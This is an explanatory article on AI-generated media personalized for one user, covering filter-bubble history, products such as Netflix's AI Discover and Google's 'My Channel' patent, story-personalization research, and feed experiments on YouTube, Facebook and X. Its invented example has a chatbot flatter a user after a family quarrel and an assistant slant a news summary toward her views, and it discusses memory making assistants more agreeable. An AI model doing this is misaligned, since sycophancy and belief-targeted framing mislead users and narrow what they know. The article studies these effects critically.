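# Personalized generated media that reinforces one user's existing preferences

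## What changes when media is made for one person

Personalized generated media is text, audio, images or video that an AI system makes for one person, using information about that person. Recommender systems, an older form of personalization, select and order existing items, such as posts or films, for each user. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era*, a survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes two inputs to personalized generation, the user's request and material that reveals the user's preferences. That material can include searches, clicks, purchases, emails, age, occupation and a face. A user profile is the stored or inferred description of a person that a system uses to personalize its output. It includes an assistant's memory of past conversations.

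Ines, an invented user, is a nurse who rents her flat, supports rent control, likes detective stories set in small harbour towns, and fell out with her sister last week. Her assistant has all of this in its memory. One evening she asks for the news, and the summary of the city council's vote on a rent cap opens with tenants who will now keep their homes. It ends with half a sentence on an economist's warning that builders will put up fewer flats. She then asks for a short story and gets a harbour-town murder in which a night nurse catches the killer, a landlord. Before bed she describes the quarrel with her sister to a chatbot, which replies that anyone in her place would have been hurt.

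The summary contains nothing false, the story is fiction, and the chatbot's reply is kind, so it would be hard to object to any one of them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about social media feeds, where every post may be permissible while a user's exposure stays persistently narrow. Any narrowing in Ines's case would show up over months of such evenings and would depend on how the software produced each item.

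### Choosing, rewriting and making

Software can fit media to Ines by choosing an existing item, rewriting one for her, or making a new one. In *Generative Recommendation*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) call these steps retrieval, repurposing and creation.

Netflix's AI Discover, which the company introduced in November 2026, helps viewers choose films but doesn't make them, so two subscribers who choose the same thriller see the same film. It is a tab on the Netflix TV app, open at first to a small group of US subscribers who watch in English. According to Cobb's *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (2026), the viewer picks a theme such as "Scare Me" or "Quick Watches", gets a list of titles, and can then follow more specific themes or press "Something Different" for a new list. Another button lets the viewer keep a title in the recommendations or stop it from reappearing.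 Some themes may reflect what the viewer has watched recently, according to WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery trial*. A Netflix spokesperson quoted in AV Club's *Netflix's new AI wants to really, really know you* (2026) said that the system responds in real time to what members tell it and keeps learning.

Netflix has also begun to do a little rewriting. Liedtke (2024), in *Netflix's 'secret sauce' tailors summaries, trailers to fit different tastes*, reported that the company adapts how it presents a title to different viewers. The film itself doesn't change. Wang and colleagues had in mind a deeper kind of rewriting, in which an "AI editor" converts a short video into different styles, or cuts it into clips on different themes, for different people. Ines's news summary is also this deeper kind, because the assistant chose what to keep from articles that journalists wrote.

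Her story is a new item, and so is every line of the chatbot's reply. In Wang and colleagues' design, an "AI creator" picks a topic and produces a video from the user's instructions and material from the web. The video can join the general stock and compete with human work for a place in the ranking. It can also go straight to the user without being ranked, if the user has clearly asked for it or has repeatedly disliked what humans made. Google has applied for a patent on a personal channel, so interest in the idea is not limited to universities.

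The line between rewriting existing material and making new material is blurry in practice, but it matters for checking the output, because readers can compare a summary with its originals but have no original to compare with a story or a piece of advice.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

People worried about media for one reader long before software could write it. In the 1990s, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab popularized the phrase "the Daily Me" for a newspaper tailored to a single person. In *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) warned that readers of a Daily Me would see only highlights of their own teams and opinion columns they already agreed with. He argued that democracy needs citizens to share experiences and to encounter topics and ideas they would not have chosen in advance. General newspapers and broadcasters supplied some of both, more or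 less as a by-product of serving everyone at once.

The sociologist Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, agreed with much of this but thought the worry was exaggerated. He replied that common experience also comes from everyday life, and that this kind was not shrinking and might even be growing. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that people could shut out opposing views before the web by choosing only newspapers and radio stations that supported their opinions.

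Sunstein described readers who do their own filtering. Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser described filtering that nobody had asked for. In an interview in The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined the bubble as a personal universe of information, built for each user by the filters of companies such as Facebook and Google. After reading on a Google blog that the company now personalized search for everyone, he and a friend tried it and got almost entirely different results. This bothered him partly because users couldn't see the filtering, and partly because what people click on is a poor guide to what they need to know.

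Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose material that agrees with them, as Ines would if she subscribed to a tenants' newsletter and nothing else. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets views like their own, whatever the cause. Ines would be in one if nearly everyone she talked to rented and favoured the cap. In Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, Sunstein describes online associations of this sort, self-selecting groups with little diversity of opinion. A filter bubble, which Chinese research often calls an information cocoon, forms when automated personalization narrows what a person sees. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Switching off personalization would remove a filter bubble, but it wouldn't change what Ines subscribes to or who her friends are.

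Whether filter bubbles in feeds did much harm is still debated. Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025) note in their encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles* that empirical work has questioned both their existence and their impact. Much of that doubt comes from experiments on feeds. Because those findings concern software that selects existing media, they apply to software that generates media only to the extent that the two work alike.

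### What generation alters

The most obvious difference is supply. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for personalized video advertising, put it in a formula. Let U(v | u, p, c) be a score for how well a video v works on user u, for product p, in context c. A conventional system has a finite pool P of finished videos and shows the one with the highest score:

v = arg max U(v | u, p, c), over all v in P

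A generative system replaces the pool P with the set of all videos it could make. That set includes everything in the pool, so the best available score can only stay the same or rise. It should rise most for people the pool served badly.

Whether that is good depends on what U measures. Suppose it measures how long Ines reads, and she reads longer when a text agrees with her. If she reads one harbour-town mystery each evening, a library with forty of them runs out after forty evenings, and the recommender has to offer a mystery set in the mountains or a novel about fishermen. The finite stock therefore adds variety to her reading, though nobody designed it to. A generator removes this limit because it can keep writing new harbour-town mysteries.

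This argument applies more to unusual tastes and local matters, such as a council vote that two reporters covered, than to national politics, where people could always find opinions they agreed with. In practice, generated stories can also be repetitive, however many there are. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the models then available, creative diversity was one of the weak points.

Generation also allows a slant in the writing itself. A recommender favours one side through its choice of articles, which a researcher can list and count. Ines's summary could draw on five newspapers from across the political range and still lean, through what comes first, which figure it drops, and whether the cap "protects" tenants or "restricts" owners, and a count of its sources would not reveal this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position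 paper that favours personalization, concedes that such models could make filter bubbles worse than recommenders do, because they affect how people process, analyse and synthesize information as well as how they discover it. The advertising proposal uses this kind of framing deliberately. Its planning module looks up whether a viewer is, say, sensitive to price or to quality, and emphasizes the product features that suit. This is ordinary salesmanship for a vacuum cleaner, but the same technique works on a rent cap, and the growing use of chatbots for news creates many opportunities to apply it.

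People also lose a common object for comparison. In WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser describes two people he knew who searched for "BP" during the oil spill. One got information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. They could discover this because each result was a public page with an address, and the two lists plainly differed. If Ines and a colleague compare their news summaries, the wording will differ even if their profiles are identical, because a model rarely generates the same text twice. Two summaries are far too few to show which differences come from their profiles and which from chance.

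Researchers are somewhat better placed, since they can send one request many times under different invented profiles. But they cannot collect what real users saw from the open web, and some of it may not exist for long. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting generated items after the user has viewed them, to prevent misuse, and warn that items built from one person's data could leak private information if others saw them. Deletion is a sensible precaution against both risks, but it also removes the evidence an auditor would want.

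In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu consider an extreme form of this personalization. The film in the title is about a man who has unknowingly spent his whole life inside a television programme. Their example is a devoted fan of Ohio State's college football team who gets articles, podcasts and conspiracy theories about a rival team, all generated for that fan alone. People share today's media bubbles with others, but this fan's idea of college football would match nobody else's, not even another Ohio State fan's.

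It is an opinion piece and a forecast, and it offers no data to show that things will go so far. Schudson's old reply also still partly applies. The fans all watch the same match on Saturday, and no generated article can change the score they saw. Ines knows her own rent just as directly. But she can't check for herself what rent caps do to building over ten years, and on questions like that, a private account could drift far from the facts before she saw anything that contradicted it.

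### Tastes, beliefs and self-image

"Existing preferences" covers at least three things, and Ines's evening involved all of them. The story suited her tastes in genre and style. The summary related to her beliefs about politics and facts. The chat reinforced her self-image, including her sense of being right and liked.

Tastes have no correct answer, so the worst likely outcome for a reader who gets more harbour mysteries is that she never finds out what else she would have enjoyed. In The Marginalian, Pariser gave the example of Netflix's rating prediction, which he called conservative because it would favour a film the viewer will surely give four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. The second film averages three stars, so a ranking by expected rating always places it lower, even though the viewer would give it five stars half the time. Viewing records can show this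 narrowing fairly directly.

Beliefs differ from preferences because some beliefs are false. A researcher can compare a summary with its sources, or test what people know and think before and after they read it. Pariser made the same distinction in *The Filter Bubble*, a text on the Who Built America? site, saying that filtering consumer products is fairly harmless but that other issues arise once personalization affects how people think.

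Effects on self-image are the hardest to study. To judge whether the chatbot was right to side with Ines, someone would need her sister's account, and the chatbot had only Ines's. The evidence has to come from many conversations over weeks, and from what happens to the user's other relationships over that time, because a single comforting reply proves nothing.

Findings about one kind of reinforcement should not stand in for findings about another. If an experiment changes people's political feeds and their opinions stay the same, that is evidence about feeds and beliefs, but almost none about flattery in a nightly chat. The position paper on personalized preferences makes a similar distinction. It accepts personalized style, tone and format, calls for safeguards on value-laden topics and in emotionally charged contexts, and says factual accuracy should be the same for everyone. But a single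 item can match someone's taste, support their beliefs and flatter them at once. Ines's story matched her taste in settings, cast a landlord as the murderer and made a nurse the hero.

### The case for personalization

None of this makes a common product for everyone the safe choice. There is far more media than anyone can look through, so help with choosing is valuable. In Bloomberg's *Netflix Aims to Use AI to Help Viewers Manage Content Overload* (2026), Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said the company uses AI because viewers are frustrated by the amount on offer and want to know what suits them right now. She has a commercial interest in saying this, but the frustration she describes is familiar.

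Accessibility is a better argument for personalized media. An assistant can put the council story into plain words for someone who reads with difficulty, translate it for a neighbour still learning the language, or turn it into audio for someone who cannot see the page. It can adapt the story for each person in these ways without knowing how they vote.

People whom mass media has never served well have the strongest claim to personalized media. A publisher needs thousands of buyers for a book to make money, so a child who wants an adventure story in a small minority language, with a hero who uses a wheelchair, may find none. Generated media doesn't need a wide audience. The position paper makes a similar argument about AI models trained on everyone's averaged preferences, which suit people close to the majority and systematically underserve the rest. Giving everyone the same model also influences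 them, and may flatten their opinions. The paper cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which prolonged use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

The paper responds to the objection that most users are already happy with the averaged models by arguing that they have never seen the alternative, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well a personalized system could serve them. This is a fair reply, but it applies equally to Ines, who is happy with her summary and has never seen the one her landlord gets.

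## How a system fits a story or programme to one person

Before Ines's assistant writes her a harbour-town murder story, it collects signals of her taste, condenses them into a profile and gives the profile to the model that writes the story. It may then score several drafts against her predicted taste and show her the highest-scoring one. It logs her reaction and uses it as a signal for the next story. Designers' choices at each step can lead to quite different stories for the same reader.

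### Collecting signals

Reading or viewing time is the easiest signal to collect, because Ines supplies it without doing anything extra. But it doesn't show whether she was absorbed, annoyed or asleep, so a system that relies on it favours whatever keeps the screen on. A rating is closer to a considered judgement, though many people never give one. Edits are more specific. If Ines rewrites an ending so that the landlord turns out to be innocent, the system can learn something about the endings she prefers, but only users who like to tinker provide this signal. Chat can reveal the most, but it is also the easiest to misinterpret. If Ines asks for a story without sisters on the evening after a quarrel with her own, she may no longer want that by the weekend.

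Researchers often work with written reviews, which are public and give reasons for a reader's opinion. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a system that rewrites novels to suit a reader, uses reviews by 780 people on the book site Goodreads. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025), a method for personalizing book descriptions, uses reviews by 400 Amazon customers. People who write reviews are not typical readers, and a method that suits them may do worse with someone whose only feedback is tapping "next".

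### Building a profile

A designer can keep a user's raw history or have a model condense it. Cui and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turn each reader's reviews into a list of preferences about plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. A reader could check and correct a profile like that more easily than a long record of clicks. But a summary favours typical preferences. If a reader had written forty reviews of harbour mysteries and one delighted review of a desert western, the summary might leave out the western.

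Dey and colleagues inferred customers' beliefs from their book reviews. They drew up 150 statements from theories of culture and a worldwide survey of values, and asked the model GPT-4o to predict whether each customer would support, oppose or be neutral towards each one. One of the statements is that success is mostly a matter of luck and connections, and that hard work generally doesn't bring it. Other software guessed each customer's personality, and their age and gender where these were missing.

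All this served only to make a book description more appealing, but such a profile gives the writing model a guess at the user's outlook, and that guess can influence any text the model writes from it. Ines never asked for a murderous landlord, but an assistant that knows she rents and supports rent control could easily have added one.

### Conditioning the generator

The simplest way to use a profile is to put it in the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request. This works with almost any model, and a user or auditor can inspect the profile and delete a line. But every prompt then includes the whole profile, even the parts irrelevant to the request.

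Retrieval is more selective because the system searches its stored memories and adds only those related to the current request to the prompt. A request for a mystery therefore brings back earlier mysteries but not the desert western. Memory may also make an assistant agree with its user more, which is a separate problem from fitting her taste.

Further training changes the model itself. Dey and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. They generated about 1,000 pairs per customer from the profiles and trained a single model on all of them. Training suits traits that stay stable long enough to be worth learning, because deleting a line of text does not undo it.

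Training may not produce much better results than a good prompt. People in user studies preferred the descriptions from Dey and colleagues' trained model more than 86% of the time. But when GPT-4o rated how interesting the descriptions were, the trained model scored 4.03 and an older prompting method scored 4.06.

Cui and colleagues compared all three approaches on chapters of old novels. They trained their writing model on example rewrites, then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded drafts that a second model predicted would satisfy the reader. On an outside evaluator called PerSE, the same base model scored 7.68 without this training, 7.50 with retrieved examples in the prompt, and 7.78 after training. On their own evaluator, the trained model won 84% of comparisons and the untrained one 52%, but this was not an independent test because the same evaluator had provided the reward during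 training. The retrieval result provides little evidence about assistants with memory, because the system retrieved example rewrites that matched the reader's preferences, not memories of the reader.

### Scoring drafts: the case of PREFINE

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, built a system that revises a story for one reader without asking that reader for feedback or training a model. It starts from a premise. One of theirs is about an architect who returns to a city to dedicate a skyscraper he designed. From there the process runs as follows:

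1. A language model writes a plot from the premise alone, knowing nothing about the reader.
2. The same model, now in the role of an expert, reads the reader's history and describes their taste in a short persona.
3. With this persona in its prompt, the model plays the reader and draws up a rubric of three to five criteria that this reader would care about.
4. The simulated reader scores the plot on each criterion, gives reasons and suggests changes.
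5. The model revises the plot, and steps 4 and 5 repeat up to seven times.

The histories were very short. In the first dataset, PerDOC, each history held one choice a person had made between two long plots, based on a criterion such as surprise or a satisfying ending. In the second, PerMPST, each history covered four films, with a synopsis, the user's IMDb review and a score from 1 to 10 for each. Ueda and Takayanagi paired these histories with new premises to create 955 cases from PerDOC and 900 from PerMPST.

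The researchers compared PREFINE with a model that had no information about the user, a model given the user's history in its prompt, and Self-Refine. Like PREFINE, Self-Refine criticizes and revises its own drafts, but it uses a fixed rubric of general qualities such as coherence and empathy. The researchers also tested PREFINE without the persona, without the rubric, and without both. Software judges picked the winner or gave the score.

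| PREFINE compared with | PerDOC: comparisons PREFINE won | PerMPST: score of the alternative (PREFINE scored 7.49) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 98% | 7.25 |
| History pasted into the prompt | 67% | 7.23 |
| Self-Refine | 83% | 7.34 |
| PREFINE without the rubric | 69% | 7.49 |
| PREFINE without the persona | 51% | 7.36 |
| PREFINE without either | 81% | 7.53 |

On PerDOC, most of the improvement came from the rubric, and adding the persona to it made almost no difference. On PerMPST, the differences are small, and the version with neither part has the highest average, though the gap is well within the margin of error. Ueda and Takayanagi attribute the small differences to short plots, which leave little to improve, and to a judge that gives similar scores to everything. They may be right, but the evidence for the rubric still comes mainly from one dataset.

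For the PerDOC percentages, Ueda and Takayanagi ran each comparison twice with the order of the plots swapped, and discarded inconsistent verdicts to guard against a judge that favours whichever plot comes first. On average they discarded 499 of the 955 comparisons. PREFINE therefore won 98% of the comparisons on which the judge gave consistent verdicts, and these were fewer than half of the total.

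In a more persuasive test, fourteen graduate students first rated some stories to give the system a history for each of them. Each student then rated four sets of three new stories, which did not include any from PREFINE's cut-down versions. PREFINE's stories averaged 7.82 out of 10. Their average rank was 1.35, where 1 is best, compared with 1.98 for Self-Refine and 2.67 for the pasted history. Students who thought their rubric suited them also tended to like their PREFINE stories more, although some may have given high scores to everything.

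The method seems to please people, but Ueda and Takayanagi measured only preference and general quality, not variety. The rubric is based on four reviews, which stand in for the reader's whole taste. If the first draft contains something odd that the rubric doesn't reward, the model could remove it in any of the seven rounds of revision.

A designer can also aim for a pattern instead of the highest score. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), two of them from Netflix, trained a small model on human-written stories and comedy routines to predict how suspenseful or funny the next passage should be. A larger model writes six versions of the passage, and the system keeps the one whose estimated effect is closest to the prediction. In one comedy routine, an ordinary model put a punchline in nearly every passage, while the human comedian left room for set-up. The method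 brought the rhythm of the generated text 12% to 35% closer to that of human work. It fits readers in general, but a system for one person could use the same kind of target, such as two unfamiliar settings a month.

### Logging the reaction and closing the loop

Logging turns this sequence into a feedback loop, in which a user's reactions shape what the system offers next, and those offerings shape the user's next reactions. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far a loop can drift.

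Suppose a user likes 60% of the stories she gets in genre A and 40% of those in genre B, and that this never changes. The system starts with half of each. After every round it gives each genre a share equal to that genre's share of all her likes. If p is A's current share, the next one is:

new p = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

In the first round, 100 stories split evenly between A and B get 30 likes for A and 20 for B, so A makes up 60% of the stories in the second round. A then gets 36 likes to B's 16, because it has more stories and each one is more likely to be liked. Its share of the likes rises to 69%. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 each round.

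| After round | A's share | A's share if B is guaranteed 10% | Likes per 100 stories at that share, without and with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50 and 50 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 52 and 52 |
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 54 and 54 |
| 3 | 77% | 77% | 55 and 55 |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 58 and 58 |
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 60 and 58 |

After ten rounds the user gets almost nothing but A, although she would still enjoy 40% of B stories. The system has done well by its own measure, because likes have risen from 50 to almost 60 per 100 stories. The mistake, if it is one, is counting likes without adjusting for how many stories of each genre were shown. Dividing each genre's likes by the number of its stories shown would give constant rates of 60% for A and 40% for B, and a system that set its shares by those rates would stop at 60% A.

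Guaranteeing B a tenth of the stories changes nothing for the first five rounds. From the sixth, it holds A at 90% and reduces likes by fewer than two per 100 stories. B still gets far less than the user's taste would suggest, but it doesn't disappear, which matters most if her tastes change. Suppose that after twenty rounds they swap, so that she likes 60% of B and 40% of A. With the guarantee, B makes up more than half of her stories after six rounds. Without it, B's share has shrunk to about 3 stories in 10,000, and recovery takes 21 rounds in theory. In practice, she might never see the B story needed to start it.

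However, the guarantee is only as good as the labels, because a generator could satisfy it by moving the harbour murder to a mountain village and changing nothing else.

Real users also find things for themselves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a simulation in which users pick from the recommender's list with a set probability and otherwise make their own choice. If the user in the illustration, without the guarantee, finds half of her stories herself, 60% of them from A, and the system counts her likes on those too, A's share of what the system offers levels off at about 76%. A search box, or a habit of asking for something particular, can have much of the effect of a quota.

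Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran a much larger loop, using language models to simulate 5,000 customers for office products and 20,000 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed a list, every simulated customer chose one item, and the recommender retrained on the choices. The researchers compared two conventional recommenders with two "generative" ones. The name is misleading because these systems generate the code that identifies an existing product, not media.

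The generative recommenders generally kept each customer's range wider, but the loop could still concentrate them on fewer codes. Narrowing was stronger when the codes reflected customers' behaviour than when they reflected what the products were. Larger models were better at keeping niche products within reach. Design choices therefore matter, at least for simulated customers who have to pick something from every list. It is not yet known whether the same holds for a system that writes a new story each night.

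### Google's "My Channel" application

In May 2025, Google filed a patent application for "My Channel", a product that would put most of this pipeline on a television. The application became public on 19 November 2026. *Google’s bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star* (Ion, 2026) reports that the system would generate videos from a person's viewing history, genre preferences, demographic information and device context. *Google’s Insane TV Patent Filing* (Barmack, 2026) also lists location and language, and reports that the channel would adjust to the viewer's behaviour.

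Barmack also quotes the filing's example of a user who watches adult movies on Saturday nights and children's movies on Friday nights. An obvious explanation is that children are watching on Fridays. In that case the profile describes a household, and a channel meant for one person has several viewers.

Slashdot's *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026) reproduces a sample prompt from the application, taken from a report by 404 Media. The prompt is for a video with the user as protagonist, and it lists the user's preferences from more to less preferred. The user's face would come from photos or videos, and the voice could come from stored commands to the TV's voice assistant. Ion notes that making the user the protagonist is one option within the system, and that the application also describes possible controls over what personal information the system collects and how it uses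 it. In one example, a cricket fan appears in the stands, cheering for India. In another, a viewer called John can choose from a crime comedy, a romantic comedy, a thriller and a science-fiction story.

A component called an "advertising stitcher" would insert advertisements into the videos. More viewing leaves room for more advertisements, so the owner of such a channel has a reason to prefer viewing time over ratings as a signal.

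No such product exists. A patent examiner has issued a final rejection, finding that the claims merely combined ideas from earlier patents on AI-customized video, recommendations and inserted advertisements. Google can still amend the claims or appeal until March. Fike (2026), in *Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel*, points out that the company has announced no plans to launch the channel. Heer (2026), in *Google Patented a 24/7 A.I. Video Stream*, adds that companies file patents for many reasons, including employees' bonuses, and that more than 300 of Google's have come out this year.

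Google's Vids software already offers a more limited version of one part of this idea. *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) announced in July that users can put a verified likeness of themselves into generated clips. They decide what to make and when to appear in it, whereas My Channel would base the programme on the user's profile.

### What reader studies have measured

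In *MirrorStories*, the best-known early experiment on personalized fiction, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) wanted to help readers who rarely find people like themselves in books. They gave 26 students three short stories each: a fable by Aesop, a generic story by a language model, and a model-written story whose main character shared the student's identity, including age, gender, ethnic background and interests. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used. The personalized stories averaged 4.22 out of 5 and the generic ones 3.37. Personalization didn't seem to obscure the moral, which nearly every student who gave an answer identified for all three kinds of story.

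The students almost certainly knew which story was about them, and one of the four qualities they rated was how personal the story felt. Each student read only one personalized story, of 250 to 300 words, so the result may partly reflect novelty. The experiment is also more about seeing oneself in a story than about getting the kind of story one likes, and Yunusov and colleagues note that they didn't look closely at preferences for genres such as mystery or romance.

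Later studies come closer to measuring taste. In a pilot by Cui and colleagues, ten people compared passages from eight books with two kinds of rewrite. Satisfaction was 3.43 for the originals and 3.51 when only the style changed, but 4.27 when the model also enriched scenes, emotions and relationships between characters. The enriched versions were slightly less faithful to the original and slightly less coherent. The exact figures don't mean much with only ten readers, but if the pattern holds, readers respond mainly to changes in the content, and a rule that allowed personalized style while protecting content would lose most of the benefit.

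Much of this research uses software instead of readers to rate stories, and the software varies in quality. When GPT-4 rated how personal the stories in the 2024 experiment felt, the correlation between its scores and the students' was as low as 0.08, which is close to none. Cui and colleagues trained an evaluator for the purpose, and it reached 0.89 against human judgements on a small sample. Even a perfect evaluator of this kind would predict only whether a reader will like a story.

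All four projects on personalized text, by Yunusov, Dey, Cui, Ueda and their colleagues, measured enjoyment, preference or quality at the time of reading. None followed readers for weeks to see whether their tastes narrowed, whether they picked different books afterwards, or whether their view of landlords or anyone else shifted. They therefore offer no evidence either way on whether personalized fiction changes people. A satisfaction survey couldn't settle the question either. The user in the illustration would report being more satisfied after ten rounds than at the start, because she likes more of what she gets, but the survey wouldn't show that genre B had almost disappeared.

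## What experiments on recommendation feeds found

Research on feeds, the lists of posts or videos that a platform selects for each user, has gone further than the studies of personalized fiction, with large experiments that measured political opinions as well as enjoyment. The results seem to conflict, because several experiments changed people's feeds without changing their opinions, while another changed opinions within seven weeks. Differences in what the researchers varied, for how long, and what they measured explain much of the conflict.

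### Who does the narrowing on YouTube

A viewing history full of far-right videos doesn't show whether the recommender led the viewer to them or the viewer went looking for them, which is called selective exposure. Researchers have also used bots to click through YouTube's recommendations, but this only shows what the software offers, not what a real person would have watched without it.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the YouTube histories of 125 people from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including 93 whose news viewing was mostly far-right, since such viewers are rare. For each person, four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched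 the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users they were compared with. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A further run with far-left viewers gave similar results. The recommender was therefore directing partisan viewers to more centrist videos, and their own choices accounted for the more partisan viewing.

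The researchers also tested how long an old preference continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 far-right videos, then watched videos from a centrist viewer's history. After 30 to 40 of these, the far-right material had disappeared from the sidebar, but a little still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to change.

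These findings describe YouTube in early 2023. YouTube made large changes to its recommender in 2019, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old version, so earlier complaints about it may have been correct. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the bots squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days. The design also treats everything a person chose as that person's own preference, although years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it. Because bots have no opinions, the experiment could measure what people would see but not how it would affect them.

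### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, and could continue for up to five videos. Each participant got either balanced lists throughout, with two videos on each side of the issue, or slanted lists, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video they were likely to agree with,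 and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives watched by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals watched by 6 points. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7 minutes longer when the list was slanted. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video left 5 minutes sooner when the list was slanted, which may be because the moderates in these samples leaned somewhat liberal.

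Slanted lists barely changed people's opinions. Liu and colleagues scored each person's policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and in most comparisons they detected no difference between slanted and balanced lists. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists left conservatives 0.03 further to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. The researchers found no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other.

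The smallest effect that the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting was between 0.02 and 0.04 on the policy scale. If 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-step question, the average would shift by 0.04, because one step is a quarter of the scale. The experiments therefore give good evidence against large immediate effects, but they could easily have missed very small ones.

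Very small effects would matter if they added up. Suppose one session moves a viewer by 0.005, which none of these experiments could have detected. After forty sessions, she has moved by 0.2 if the shifts accumulate, but by almost nothing if each one fades before the next. Researchers can't tell which happens from a single session, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also ignored what a viewer had watched before the session. The treatment was fairly mild, since the two kinds of list differed by one video in four and viewers could still pick the opposing one.

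The videos' content had a clearer effect than the mix of recommendations. Among moderates who got slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose every video and showed participants either a sequence that became steadily more extreme or one that stayed at the same level. Which sequence participants saw made no difference to their opinions, but moderates did respond to which side the videos took. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the weak results for the recommendations more believable.

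### Switching the algorithm off at Meta

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They replaced some users' usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first, and studied the effects over three months.

These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization didn't change significantly.

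A second experiment tested the filter-bubble worry more directly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the prominence of posts from sources that shared the user's politics. This didn't make people less polarized either.

Both experiments removed or weakened a feature of the feed for people who already used Facebook or Instagram and may have had that feature for years. They did not test the effect of introducing it, so they do not show that feed algorithms have no effect on political attitudes.

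### Switching it on at X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. They could do both because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

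This gave them two experiments. They compared chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who did not, and algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it. The table shows how many percentage points each switch added to or took from the share of users who fitted each description.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
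| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't hold a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts on X | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching on are statistically significant, but none from switching off are. Switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index combining all of Gauthier and colleagues' questions on policy and current events. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person in the middle would move past about 5% of the others. The change is modest, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks, and about one participant in seven admitted to not sticking to the assigned feed most of the time. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people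 identified with.

The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. X's algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and some users start following accounts they find there. The chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these users still see those accounts after switching the algorithm off.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these users had viewed a chronological feed after the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never switched.

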